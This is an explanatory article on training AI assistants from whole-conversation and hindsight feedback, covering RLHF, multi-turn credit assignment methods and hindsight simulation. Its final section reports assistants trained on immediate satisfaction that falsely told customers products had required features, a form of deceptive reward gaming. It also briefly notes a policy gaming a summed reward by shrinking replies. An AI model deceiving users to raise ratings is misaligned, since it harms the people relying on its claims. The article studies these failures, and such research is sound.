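# Training AI assistants on the outcomes of human-AI interaction

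## From rating one answer to judging an interaction

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what those systems do. It became widely known through ChatGPT. The large language model behind such an assistant first learns to predict the next piece of text on web pages. This alone does not make it follow instructions or answer truthfully, so developers use human feedback as a second training target.

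The feedback used to train AI assistants is usually output-level, which means that people rate or compare single answers without seeing what followed. For example, a paid rater reads a request and two possible replies, then picks the better one. Interaction-level feedback is a signal about a whole exchange between a person and an AI system, or about its consequences, such as whether the person finished the job. The two can conflict, so a model trained on one may do worse by the other.

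### How comparisons become training

The modern form of the method comes from work on games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which behaviour was better. About an hour of human judging was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, without anyone having written a formula for the behaviour.

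Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to a general-purpose language model, GPT-3, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). First, contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward. Finally, they adjusted the original model so that its answers earned more reward. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply.

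Turning "A is better than B" into a number takes a statistical assumption. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which ties the probability that a person prefers A to the difference between two hidden scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the formula predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The probability would be 50% if the scores were equal and about 95% if A scored three points higher. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives an estimate of who will win. To fit the scores, developers penalise the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the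 rater picks B. Training on thousands of comparisons adjusts the scores to reduce these penalties, which brings the predictions closer to the raters' choices. Adding ten points to every answer's score would change no prediction, because the formula uses only the gap between scores, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with others.

Developers then train the policy to maximise its average score from the reward model minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to that model. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards odd text unlike anything the raters compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

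The literature mostly uses two algorithms for this. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which the policy writes new answers and each update makes the better-than-expected ones more probable. A cap removes any incentive to change the policy much in one update. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in the paper of that name. With DPO, developers skip the separate reward model and use stored comparisons to make each preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference.

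The method worked very well by its own measure. Raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But that measure was again a count of preferred single answers, and the training used single answers too. In its final step, as Ouyang and colleagues describe it, the model receives a prompt, gives one response and gets a reward, and the episode ends before any user can reply. The raters had not written most of the prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that a rater's reading of a request could differ from what its author wanted. For a while they also asked raters to mark answers as "potentially harmful", but they stopped because this took too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text, which a rater cannot see from a single answer.

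Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that describes the field as of 2026, that developers can now generate some comparisons automatically where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. For longer conversations, though, they normally collect a preference only on the reply to the final prompt, even though the rater may have read ten earlier turns.

### Three things a judgement can be about

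The mathematics also allows whole interactions to be compared. Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of behaviour, and found this significantly more helpful than comparing single moments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the Bradley-Terry formula for trajectories, which are full sequences of situations and actions, and scores each trajectory by adding up the rewards along it. For an assistant, the trajectory is the whole conversation, from the user's first message to the end, and a single answer is a trajectory of length one.

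When an interaction has several turns, the value of a reply includes its effect on later replies. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a seller who opens with too high a price. The opening looks like a mistake on its own, but it may be a sensible first move in a negotiation that ends well, and someone rating only that line cannot tell. Replaying old transcripts does not help much either. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on conversations with language models, points out that many multi-turn tests fix the history or the target reply in advance, so a model can never get new information by asking a question.

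Judging the whole conversation repairs this, and a later section covers the methods. But it still leaves out what happens after the conversation ends. A user may warmly thank the assistant for a document and never open it again. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a household robot that folds laundry. Its owner can comment on one movement, on how it folded one item, on today's session or on its behaviour in general. All of these comments are about what the robot did. They leave out whether people can find their clothes later, which is arguably what the owner bought the robot for.

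Some researchers train directly on what happens after a response. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, use data in which each text is paired with a number measuring the reader's response. As the title suggests, such numbers need care, because a text and an outcome can be correlated without one causing the other. For example, if people in a hurry send short requests and also abandon most drafts, short requests will seem to cause bad writing.

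A made-up case shows how much a verdict can depend on which of the three objects of judgement is used. A tenant asks an assistant for a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler. Assistant A writes a fluent letter demanding a repair, and a rater gives it 4 out of 5. The tenant says it is not quite what she needs. A revises it twice, and the rater gives each version a 4, but the tenant abandons the draft. A never found out that she wanted to get out of her lease. Assistant B starts by asking what she hopes to get from the landlord. The rater gives this reply a 2 because the tenant asked for a letter and it doesn't contain one. The tenant explains, B writes a letter that the rater gives a 5, and the tenant sends it.

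A's replies have an average rating of 4.0, and B's have an average of 3.5. Adding up the ratings widens the gap to 12 against 7, because A failed to understand her and so had more replies to be rated. But B did clearly better if we judge by what happened to the letter.

Now consider what training would do with the first turn, where both assistants face the same message. If the ratings served as rewards, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that a rater prefers A's instant letter to B's question about 88% of the time. Training on such comparisons makes the question rarer. The letter that earned 5 then disappears as well, although nobody marked it down, because B could write it only after the tenant had answered. Telling raters to be kinder to questions would not solve the problem, since plenty of requests need none, and an assistant that queries everything is a nuisance. A question is worth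 asking when the answer changes what comes next, and one has to see what comes next to know. (One tenant would be thin evidence, of course. She might have dropped A's letter because the boiler came back on.)

An experiment by Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), reported in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, supports this worry. They suspected that standard labelling leads assistants to guess at the meaning of an ambiguous request instead of asking. They took factual questions with several defensible answers and simulated a user for each answer. When the model asked a clarifying question, the simulated user replied and the model tried again. The researchers then labelled the opening reply by whether the final answer was the one each user had in mind, and gave ties to the direct answer so that the model would not learn to ask needlessly. Across three small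 base models, training on these labels raised F1, which combines how many of the expected answers a model finds with how many of its answers are right, by 4 to 5% over training on standard labels. The gain is modest, the questions had answers of only a few words, and another language model, GPT-4, played the users in the tests. Still, the experiment shows that looking one exchange further ahead can change which opening reply deserves the reward.

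### What depends on the person as well as the model

It is easy to observe whether the tenant sent her letter. Three other properties of an interaction are harder to observe, and much of the interest in interaction-level feedback comes from the hope of training for them.

Calibrated reliance means following the AI when it is right and one's own judgement when the AI is wrong. Suppose three travellers ask an assistant for the time of the last train, and it gives two of them a time that is an hour too late. One of these checks the timetable and gets home. The other trusts the assistant and spends the night at the station, which is over-reliance, or accepting wrong advice. The third gets the correct time but doubts it and pays for a taxi, which is under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice. The first two travellers received the same answer, so a rater who sees only that answer can judge its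 accuracy but not which of them relied on it sensibly.

Coordination means that the person and the system work from the same understanding of the task and their contributions fit together, so that neither undoes the other's work. For example, a user writes the opening of a report and asks for help with the rest, but the assistant returns a complete report with a new opening. The text may be excellent, and a rater who sees only the text will probably like it, even though the assistant has replaced the opening that the user spent a morning writing.

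People coordinate in conversation partly by acknowledging what the other person has said or asking what they meant, and standard training appears to make models do this less. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) tracked how well a small open model, Mistral 7B, agreed with people on when to acknowledge, ask a clarifying question or ask a follow-up question. Agreement on all three fell as DPO training went on, but not during the earlier stage of imitating good examples. After PPO, the rate of these moves dropped by 7.0% on average. *STaR-GATE* (2024), a paper on teaching models to ask questions, offers a likely reason: such methods optimise single-turn replies, so models learn to answer without any information beyond the first prompt. These are small models from several years ago, and the effect may well be larger or smaller in current assistants.

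Adaptation means that, over repeated use, the system's replies come to suit the person and the person's habits and skills change too. Suppose an assistant corrects a Spanish learner's email every week. After six months, she may need only the occasional accent corrected, or she may have stopped trying and be pasting in English for the assistant to translate. A faultless Spanish email from the assistant in week 26 is consistent with either outcome. Her idea of a good answer may also have changed. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the same subject, Lambert observes that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context, which is awkward for a procedure that collects a label once and trains on it many times.

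All these problems arise because the reward model takes only a prompt and an answer as input. That input leaves out what the traveller believed before she asked, what she did afterwards, and what the learner could write unaided last spring. Two people who send the same message and receive the same reply therefore produce the same reward, even if their outcomes differ. A longer transcript helps with assessing coordination, because much of it is visible in the text. To assess reliance, developers also need to know what the person decided and whether the advice was right. To assess adaptation, they need records from many sessions, probably including some from times when the assistant was absent.

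Developers can get this information in two ways. An elicited signal is feedback that people give when asked, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two replies shown side by side, or answers to a questionnaire a week later. An inferred signal is feedback that developers infer from what people would have done anyway, such as rephrasing a question, deleting a paragraph or sending the letter. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey of research on people working with AI agents, has a similar category of implicit feedback, which a system infers from users' actions rather than their explicit statements. Either kind of signal can provide information about any of the three objects of judgement. For example, the tenant could report in a questionnaire that she sent the letter, or the assistant's software could record that she copied it into an email.

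## Comparing whole conversations and crediting single replies

A judgement of a whole conversation is a single verdict, but the policy writes one reply at a time. Before developers can train on the verdict, they need to work out how much each reply contributed to the result, so that they know which replies to make more probable. This is called credit assignment. In the tenant's case, the good result followed both the assistant's question and its letter, but it might also have followed a sympathetic remark about cold flats that made no difference.

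### A conversation as a series of decisions

Researchers usually describe a conversation as a sequential decision problem. The state is everything the user and the assistant have written so far, and the action is the assistant's next reply. The user's response creates a new state, and this repeats until the conversation ends. The finished conversation gets a score, or a judge compares it with another that began with the same request. The assistant can't see what the user wants unless the user reveals it.

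In their survey, Li and colleagues define the goal of training as maximizing the average total "utility" over all turns, where utility can mean correctness, teaching quality, safety or satisfaction. In the methods below, nearly all of the utility comes at the end of the conversation, which makes it hard to credit individual replies.

The simplest solution is to give every reply the score of the whole conversation. If a conversation with four replies scores 0.8, each of the four gets 0.8, including the sympathetic remark. This can work because, over many conversations, useful questions will turn up more often in good ones than in bad ones, while the remark will turn up about equally often in both. But it can take a great many conversations, because scores also vary with the user, the other replies and luck, which can hide the contribution of any one reply.

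Estimating how the conversation would have gone with a different reply in the same state gives a clearer picture of a reply's effect. Reinforcement learning has three standard quantities for this. The value of a state is the average final score if the policy continues from there as usual. The Q-value of a reply is the average final score if the assistant gives that reply and then continues as usual. The advantage is the Q-value minus the value, so it is positive for a reply that is better than the policy's average reply in that state.

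Suppose a user asks for a speech for her sister's wedding. The assistant can write a draft at once or ask what the couple are like. Developers simulate three continuations of each option and score the resulting conversations from 0 to 1. The conversations with the immediate draft score 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2, an average of 0.4, and those with the question score 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, an average of 0.7. If the policy currently chooses each option half the time, the value of the state is 0.55. The question then has an advantage of +0.15 and the draft −0.15, so training should make the question more likely. PPO would use the size of the advantages, while DPO would use only the ranking of the two replies.

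Averaging matters because a single continuation can mislead. If the developers had simulated only one continuation per reply, the draft would have had a one in nine chance of scoring higher (0.7 against 0.6) and the same chance of a tie. Even with three per reply, the estimated gap of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.16, so it is weak evidence about this one request. Training can tolerate some of this noise because errors on different requests partly cancel out.

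### Preferences between finished conversations

Lang and colleagues did early formal work on the case where the only feedback is which of two finished conversations is better. Their method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), starts with a preference model that takes two complete conversations with the same opening and estimates the probability that a judge prefers the first.

An ordinary reward model scores each conversation separately, so if conversation X scores above Y and Y scores above Z, X must also score above Z. Real preferences can instead form a cycle, for example if X beats Y on accuracy, Y beats Z on speed and Z beats X on warmth. A model that compares pairs directly can represent this cycle, but then there may be no best conversation to aim for. The goal is therefore a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, which in game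 theory means a situation where no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

They search for it by self-play, in which the policy competes against itself by producing two conversations from the same request for the preference model to compare. Suppose judges prefer a conversation that opens with a question to one that opens with a draft 70% of the time, and the policy currently opens with a question 10% of the time. An opening question then wins 68% of the time, because it faces a draft in 90% of comparisons and another question, which it beats half the time, in the rest. An opening draft wins 48% of the time. The update multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(η × win rate), where η is the learning rate, and rescales the results to add up to one. With η = 1, the probability of asking rises from 10% to about 12%. The full update also includes KL penalties like the one in ordinary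 RLHF.

The same calculation applies to replies in the middle of a conversation, but the opposing conversation always starts from the original request, even if the reply comes in turn six. The reply's win rate therefore measures it against conversations that took a different path from the start, as well as against other ways of rescuing the current conversation.

Nobody can play out every possible reply, so the researchers train a critic, a second network that estimates how well the conversation will go from a given state. They prove that MTPO reaches the equilibrium when it keeps a separate table entry for every state. The version for language models replaces the table with networks and drops one of the KL penalties, so the proof does not directly cover it.

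For their main experiment, the researchers built a task called Education Dialogue, in which a teacher model explains a topic to a student model. The teacher is not given the student's preferred way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on work, in advance. A large model, Gemini Ultra, wrote the original conversations and chose the better of each pair, so the results reflect that model's preferences about teaching. The policies were small, with 770 million or 3 billion parameters.

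For comparison, the researchers also trained teachers on judgements of single replies, telling the judge to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation. Gemini Ultra preferred teachers trained with the best variant of MTPO in 72% of comparisons with the smaller model and in over 90% with the larger one. Part of that gain comes from the new algorithm. Ordinary RLHF with a reward model for whole conversations is a fairer test of the feedback alone. It beat single-reply RLHF only 55% of the time with the smaller model but 82% of the time with the larger one. At least for this judge, instructions to think ahead seem to work less well than seeing how the conversation ends.

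In a second experiment, a model played a car dealer trying to sell at the highest price. Because the price provided an exact reward, the researchers could compare training on it with training on preferences between sales conversations. MTPO trained on preference data reached an average reward of 58.6, compared with 58.4 for reinforcement learning on the actual price and 53.2 for RLHF with a reward model. In this experiment, comparisons of whole conversations were nearly as useful for training as the exact price.

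### Scoring a reply by its simulated continuations

MTPO relies on a critic to predict how conversations will turn out. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, instead generate continuations and average their scores, as in the wedding speech example. They call the result the multiturn-aware reward (MR):

MR(reply) = average over simulated continuations of R(whole conversation)

R = task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + judged interactivity

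Task success compares the final product with a reference solution, for example by running tests on code or measuring a document's overlap with a target article. The middle term is a length penalty, which subtracts λ for each token, up to a limit of 1. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. For code and mathematics the researchers used λ = 0.0005, so the penalty reaches its limit at 2,000 tokens. For the last term, another language model rates from 0 to 1 how well the assistant engaged with the user and asked relevant questions.

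With these weights, a conversation that fails at the task can earn a higher reward than one that succeeds, if it is shorter and more interactive. Suppose one conversation ends with code that passes every test, but takes 2,000 tokens and scores 0.5 for interactivity. Its reward is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. Another ends with code that fails, but takes only 400 tokens and scores 0.8 for interactivity. Its reward is 0 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6. Developers who care mostly about the code would need to weight the terms differently.

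Wu and colleagues produced the continuations with a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. They gave it a hidden goal and told it to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes. For each candidate reply, they simulated three continuations of up to two further turns. They then used the rewards to select good replies for the policy to imitate, to build pairs of preferred and rejected replies for DPO, or to train the policy directly with PPO.

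In one of their examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote a complete function at once and, without asking the user, made it remove punctuation and common words too. The trained model first asked about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the complete function. The multiturn-aware reward was higher for the questions because, in the continuations, the user's answers led to correct code. In a test on document writing, looking ahead by one to three turns also did better than applying the same reward formula to the immediate reply alone.

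The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model. Wu and colleagues report that task performance was 18.5% higher than with their best baseline, the same model instructed to ask questions. This is a relative improvement on low scores. Accuracy on difficult mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, the pass rate on coding problems from 11.0% to 13.0%, and document overlap from 35.0 to 36.8 on a scale of 100. Judged interactivity rose by 46.3% on average, but the reward included a similar rating, so that gain is less surprising.

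Training also made the model ask too many clarifying questions. On a separate set of ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. The length penalty discourages unnecessary questions but evidently did not eliminate them.

Wu and colleagues then tested the model with 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Each person wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original model, the original model with instructions to be proactive, or the trained model. They exchanged at least eight turns with it and rated the experience along the way. Compared with the original model, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. It was also 15.6% faster than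 the instructed model, which tended to ask unnecessary questions. Some participants still complained that the trained model made them repeat themselves.

This is better evidence than the simulations, since real people benefited from a model trained on simulated users. But the participants had to complete eight turns, so the study could not show whether an impatient user would have left after the second question. They were also paid to write, and nobody checked whether the documents were useful to them later.

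### Inferring credit from the final result

Simulated continuations give a direct estimate of a reply's effect, but developers have to spend compute on them at every turn. Developers can instead use finished conversations with known results to train a model to divide the credit among the replies.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SWEET-RL*, credit single replies using a critic that receives information the policy never gets. They built ColBench, a set of tasks in which an assistant works with a simulated person on a piece of software. In the programming half, the assistant receives a rough description of a Python function and has up to ten rounds to ask about the details. The simulated person has the reference code and can explain it in words but not write it. The assistant succeeds only if its final function passes all ten hidden tests. In the design half, the assistant writes a web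 page, and the simulated person describes how it differs from a reference page.

The critic also receives the reference solution, which makes its task much easier. Suppose a user wants a function that removes duplicate customers from a list, and the reference code keeps the most recent record of each. The critic can use this code to recognise "Which record should I keep?" as a crucial question. The policy does not see the reference code, so it has to learn to ask. The developers discard the critic after training, so the finished assistant does not need a reference solution.

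To train the critic, Zhou and colleagues take two conversations about the same task, one with a better result than the other. The critic scores every reply, and they add up the scores in each conversation. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns the difference between the totals into a predicted probability that the first conversation did better. For example, if the replies in the first conversation score 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6, and those in the second score 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, the totals are 1.2 and 0.2 and the prediction is 73%, ignoring a scaling factor. Training then proceeds as it does for a reward model.

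This one comparison doesn't show which reply deserves the credit. The critic can learn this only from many pairs, as some kinds of reply appear more often in the better conversations. If two kinds of reply always appeared together, the results couldn't separate their effects. The reference solution helps because it lets the critic recognise a useful question by its content as well as by the conversations it appears in.

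The final stage uses only the stored conversations. At each turn, the policy generates 16 replies, the critic ranks them, and DPO trains the policy to prefer a reply from the top half to one from the bottom half.

On the programming tasks, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 6.9% of the time when it had to answer at once and 22.4% of the time when it could ask questions. Applying DPO to whole conversations, without a critic, raised this to 34.4%. SWEET-RL raised it to 40.4%, the same as GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. When the critic lacked the reference solution, the success rate was 31.2%, lower than with no critic. SWEET-RL also did worse than plain DPO with only 3,000 training samples. So the method helps when the critic has both the extra information and enough data.

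The critic's score for a reply is an average over its tokens. In another variant, the researchers used a sum instead, and the policy wrote shorter and shorter replies until its success rate collapsed to 3.6%.

In many tasks there is no reference solution. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, derive the credit from the final score alone. Their method, ITPO, uses a second copy of the language model. For each token in a reply, they compare the probability from this copy with the probability from a frozen original:

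score of a reply = β × sum over its tokens of log(probability from the copy / probability from the original)

They train the copy so that the scores of all replies in a conversation add up to a good prediction of its result. This makes the copy give a higher probability to text typical of successful conversations. Earlier work used the scores of individual tokens as rewards, but Wang and colleagues found that these fluctuated during training and that words such as "with" and "please" got high scores. The totals for whole replies stabilized much sooner.

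The scale of the totals still drifted, so the researchers added a version that divides the actual result among the replies. Each reply's share is proportional to exp(score / η), where η now controls how evenly the credit is spread. If three replies score 2, 0 and 1 with η = 1, their shares are 67%, 9% and 24%. A final result of 0.8 then gives them rewards of 0.53, 0.07 and 0.20. A very small η gives nearly everything to the top reply, and a very large one splits the reward almost evenly. When the final result is zero, every reply gets zero, even if one of them was an excellent question.

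The researchers tested ITPO on mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical consultations, using simulated users and a 3-billion-parameter policy. The gains depend on the measure. In one set of runs, dividing the reward this way improved the tutoring score by 34.4% over giving every reply the same reward, but that score includes a penalty for length. Accuracy alone rose from 29.1% to 32.5%, and it reached 30.0% even when the reward was divided at random. In the same runs, document overlap rose from 37.4 to 44.8 and the diagnosis measure from 65.1 to 69.2.

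Wang and colleagues also checked whether ITPO assigned credit sensibly. Three experts marked the best and worst reply in each of 32 conversations. The normalised version of ITPO agreed with 48 of these 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance and 58 for Gemini 3.0 Pro, a much larger model. This is encouraging, but the experts judged the quality of each reply, which may differ from its contribution to the result, since a badly worded question can still draw out a crucial fact.

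### What each method costs and assumes

| Method | How a reply gets credit | Main source of noise | Main cost | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTPO (Lang and colleagues) | Predicted chance that the conversation will beat another by the same policy | Errors in the critic | Pairs of new conversations throughout training | The preference model stays accurate as the policy changes |
| CollabLLM (Wu and colleagues) | Average score of simulated continuations | Only three continuations per reply | Simulated turns for every candidate reply | Simulated users respond as people would, and two turns are enough |
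| SWEET-RL (Zhou and colleagues) | Score from a critic that has the reference solution | Errors in the critic, especially with little data | Thousands of stored conversations | A reference solution exists and defines success |
| ITPO (Wang and colleagues) | Share of the final score | Scores that shift during training | New conversations and a second model to train | Replies typical of good conversations helped to cause the good results |

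The computation needed to simulate continuations grows quickly. With CollabLLM's settings, each candidate reply needs up to six further exchanges, so a five-turn conversation with two candidates per turn needs up to 60. Wang and colleagues estimate that such sampling in earlier work on reasoning required eight to ten times as many samples.

In return, CollabLLM more plausibly measures cause and effect. Wu and colleagues argue that methods based on finished conversations only pick up correlations, as in the earlier example of hurried users and short requests. CollabLLM avoids this by holding the conversation so far fixed and changing only the reply. However, it measures the effect on a simulated user, and the section on coordination discusses whether such users resemble people.

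The four methods are hard to compare because no paper tests its method against the other three in its main experiments, and the papers use different models, users and tasks. For code with a known solution, SWEET-RL seems the natural choice, since the reference solution made such a large difference. But much of what people ask assistants for has no reference solution, which CollabLLM's formula also needs. MTPO only needs someone to judge which of two conversations was better, so it is the easiest to apply to open-ended help, but its evidence comes from the oldest and smallest models.

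### What people compare when they compare conversations

In all these experiments, a program or a language model judged each conversation. If people are to do it instead, developers also need to know what those people are judging. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues) distinguishes three things a person might be judging when they watch two stretches of behaviour and pick one.

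The person may compare partial return, which is the reward collected during the stretch. They may compare regret, which adds up how far each decision fell short of the best available one. Or they may compare the change in expected return, which also counts how good the position is at the end:

change in expected return = reward collected + value of the final position − value of the starting position

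Here the value of a position assumes the best possible play from then on.

The study uses a simple game in which a delivery vehicle loses one point for every move, gains one for every coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. If the goal is five moves away, the starting position is worth 45 points. One driver spends three moves going the wrong way to collect two coins, which gives a partial return of −1 and leaves the vehicle eight moves from the goal, in a position worth 42. Another driver makes three moves straight towards the goal, which gives a partial return of −3 but leaves the vehicle in a position worth 48. The coin collector did better by partial return, but lost four points by change in expected return (−1 + 42 − 45), while the other driver lost none (−3 + 48 − 45). Regret always agrees with change in expected return in a game without chance, so it gives the same result here.

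A clarifying question gives the user nothing yet, but it puts the assistant in a better position to help. Suppose people see only the first two turns of two conversations, one in which the assistant asks a question and one in which it writes a draft immediately. People who judge by what the user has received so far will prefer the draft, while people who judge which reply was the better decision may prefer the question. If the developers assume the wrong basis for comparison, they will infer the wrong rewards from sensible choices.

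Showing people complete conversations removes part of the problem. If two conversations start with the same request and have both ended, they have the same starting value and no further reward can follow, so partial return and change in expected return rank them the same way. Ranking them by regret can still give a different order, because a poor decision can turn out well by luck. An assistant that guesses the wedding speech should be funny may happen to be right and write an excellent speech, but not asking may still have been a mistake.

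Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether they could steer people towards a particular way of comparing paths. They taught participants the rules and rewards of the delivery game, then asked them to choose between pairs of paths. When the screen displayed each path's partial return or regret, people's choices followed the displayed number more closely than a control group's did. Each group had about 40 people. This is only a proof of concept, because in practice developers do not know the true rewards needed to calculate these numbers.

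Training people to make a particular comparison also worked, with ten people in each group. When the participants moved to a different game, the training carried over for partial return but not for regret. The researchers suspect that calculating regret while learning a new game was too tiring. Untrained people's choices also already matched regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

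The easiest intervention was to change the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, but with only nine people in each group, this could have been chance. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to think about expected outcomes. The only significant shift was towards regret, which the researchers had not intended.

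These small studies used a grid game with known rewards, and conversations are far messier, but they suggest that the wording of a question can change what a preference means. Raters asked "Which conversation got the user a better result?" may favor an assistant that guessed and got lucky, while those asked "Which assistant made better choices?" may favor one that asked the user a question instead of guessing. Developers could test this by giving the two questions to different raters for the same pairs of conversations, including some in which a bad decision happened to turn out well.

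## Asking for feedback after the consequences are known

Someone who rates a conversation as soon as it ends is partly predicting how things will turn out. The tenant with the broken boiler can tell at once whether an assistant was polite, but she can't yet know whether its letter will get her out of her lease. Much of what she expects may come from the assistant itself, so training can raise her rating either by improving the help or by making her too optimistic about it.

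*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a training method that addresses this problem. It uses hindsight feedback, a judgement people give after seeing the real or simulated consequences of an interaction.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define the user's utility as the total reward from what happens after the conversation, with later rewards counting for less:

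U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺr_N

Here r₀ is the reward right after the conversation, N is how far ahead one looks, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. There are then two ways to estimate this utility before the consequences arrive:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from what the user believes

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from a world model

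Here, s is the state of the world, such as a television's actual features, and z is the user's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the expected utility if the world is in state s and the user acts on state of mind z. A world model predicts the results of actions, and in this work it is a language model. Both formulas contain z because the assistant's words affect what the user does. In the foresight value, z also determines which world the user imagines, so a false claim can raise the estimate without improving the actual outcome.

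In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer has it. An assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while one trained on hindsight feedback said that none did.

The scoring rule in these experiments gives a customer 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an item that lacks the required feature. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scores 1. Suppose the customer hears the false claim, is 90% sure it is true and picks what she thinks is the cheapest 8K television. Her expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If she hears the honest answer, she buys nothing and scores 0. If these values were used as scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, she would prefer the false answer about 69% of the time. After unpacking the television and finding that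 it isn't 8K, she would value the false answer at −1 and prefer it only about 27% of the time.

A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), counted such claims about the cheapest item in the same kind of shop. Where the model's product information ruled out the requested feature, a small model, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the item had it in 11.8% of cases before training on immediate satisfaction and 67.9% after. Where the information left the feature unspecified, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that training had mainly changed what it told customers and had not made it much more confused about the products.

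### Simulating the consequences

The new method adds two steps between the conversation and the feedback. First, the user decides what to do, which in the shop means buying one of three items or leaving. Second, the world model simulates the result. The evaluator then compares the conversation with one from another shop, knowing how both visits turned out. These comparisons train the assistant through PPO or DPO as usual.

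Liang and colleagues used one model, Llama-3.1-70B, as the customer, the evaluator and the world model. The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each item had a price and eight features, all visible to the assistant, while the customer saw at most the prices. The customer gets limited information about the outcome under "partial hindsight", such as whether the item she bought meets her requirement, and full information under "oracle hindsight".

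The central theoretical claim is that simulated outcomes remove the incentive to mislead users, even if the world model makes mistakes. The key condition is that what the assistant says affects the simulated outcome only through what the user then does. Developers can meet this condition by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The world model then works from the product list and the purchase, so a television has the resolution given on the list, whatever the assistant said about it. The evaluator still reads the conversation, so a charming manner can still affect the comparison.

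Liang and colleagues also prove that feedback improves as evaluators see further ahead. The consequences they haven't seen can change the difference in utility between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 for N = 0, about 1.1 for N = 20 and about 0.13 for N = 40. The proof assumes that evaluators observe real outcomes and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. It supports showing evaluators more of the future, but its guarantee doesn't cover simulated futures that are wrong.

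### Results from the shop

In tests with simulated customers, training on immediate feedback left customers very satisfied but with bad purchases. Llama-2-7b, trained with PPO, averaged 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, and −0.71 for utility. Partial hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people recruited through the website Prolific. They drew 10 shopping scenarios at random from their test set and assigned 20 people to each. Half of each group used an assistant trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Both assistants were versions of Llama-3-8b trained with DPO. The participants asked about the required feature or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement, and everyone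 gave a second rating. Finally, the buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which was the measure of regret.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

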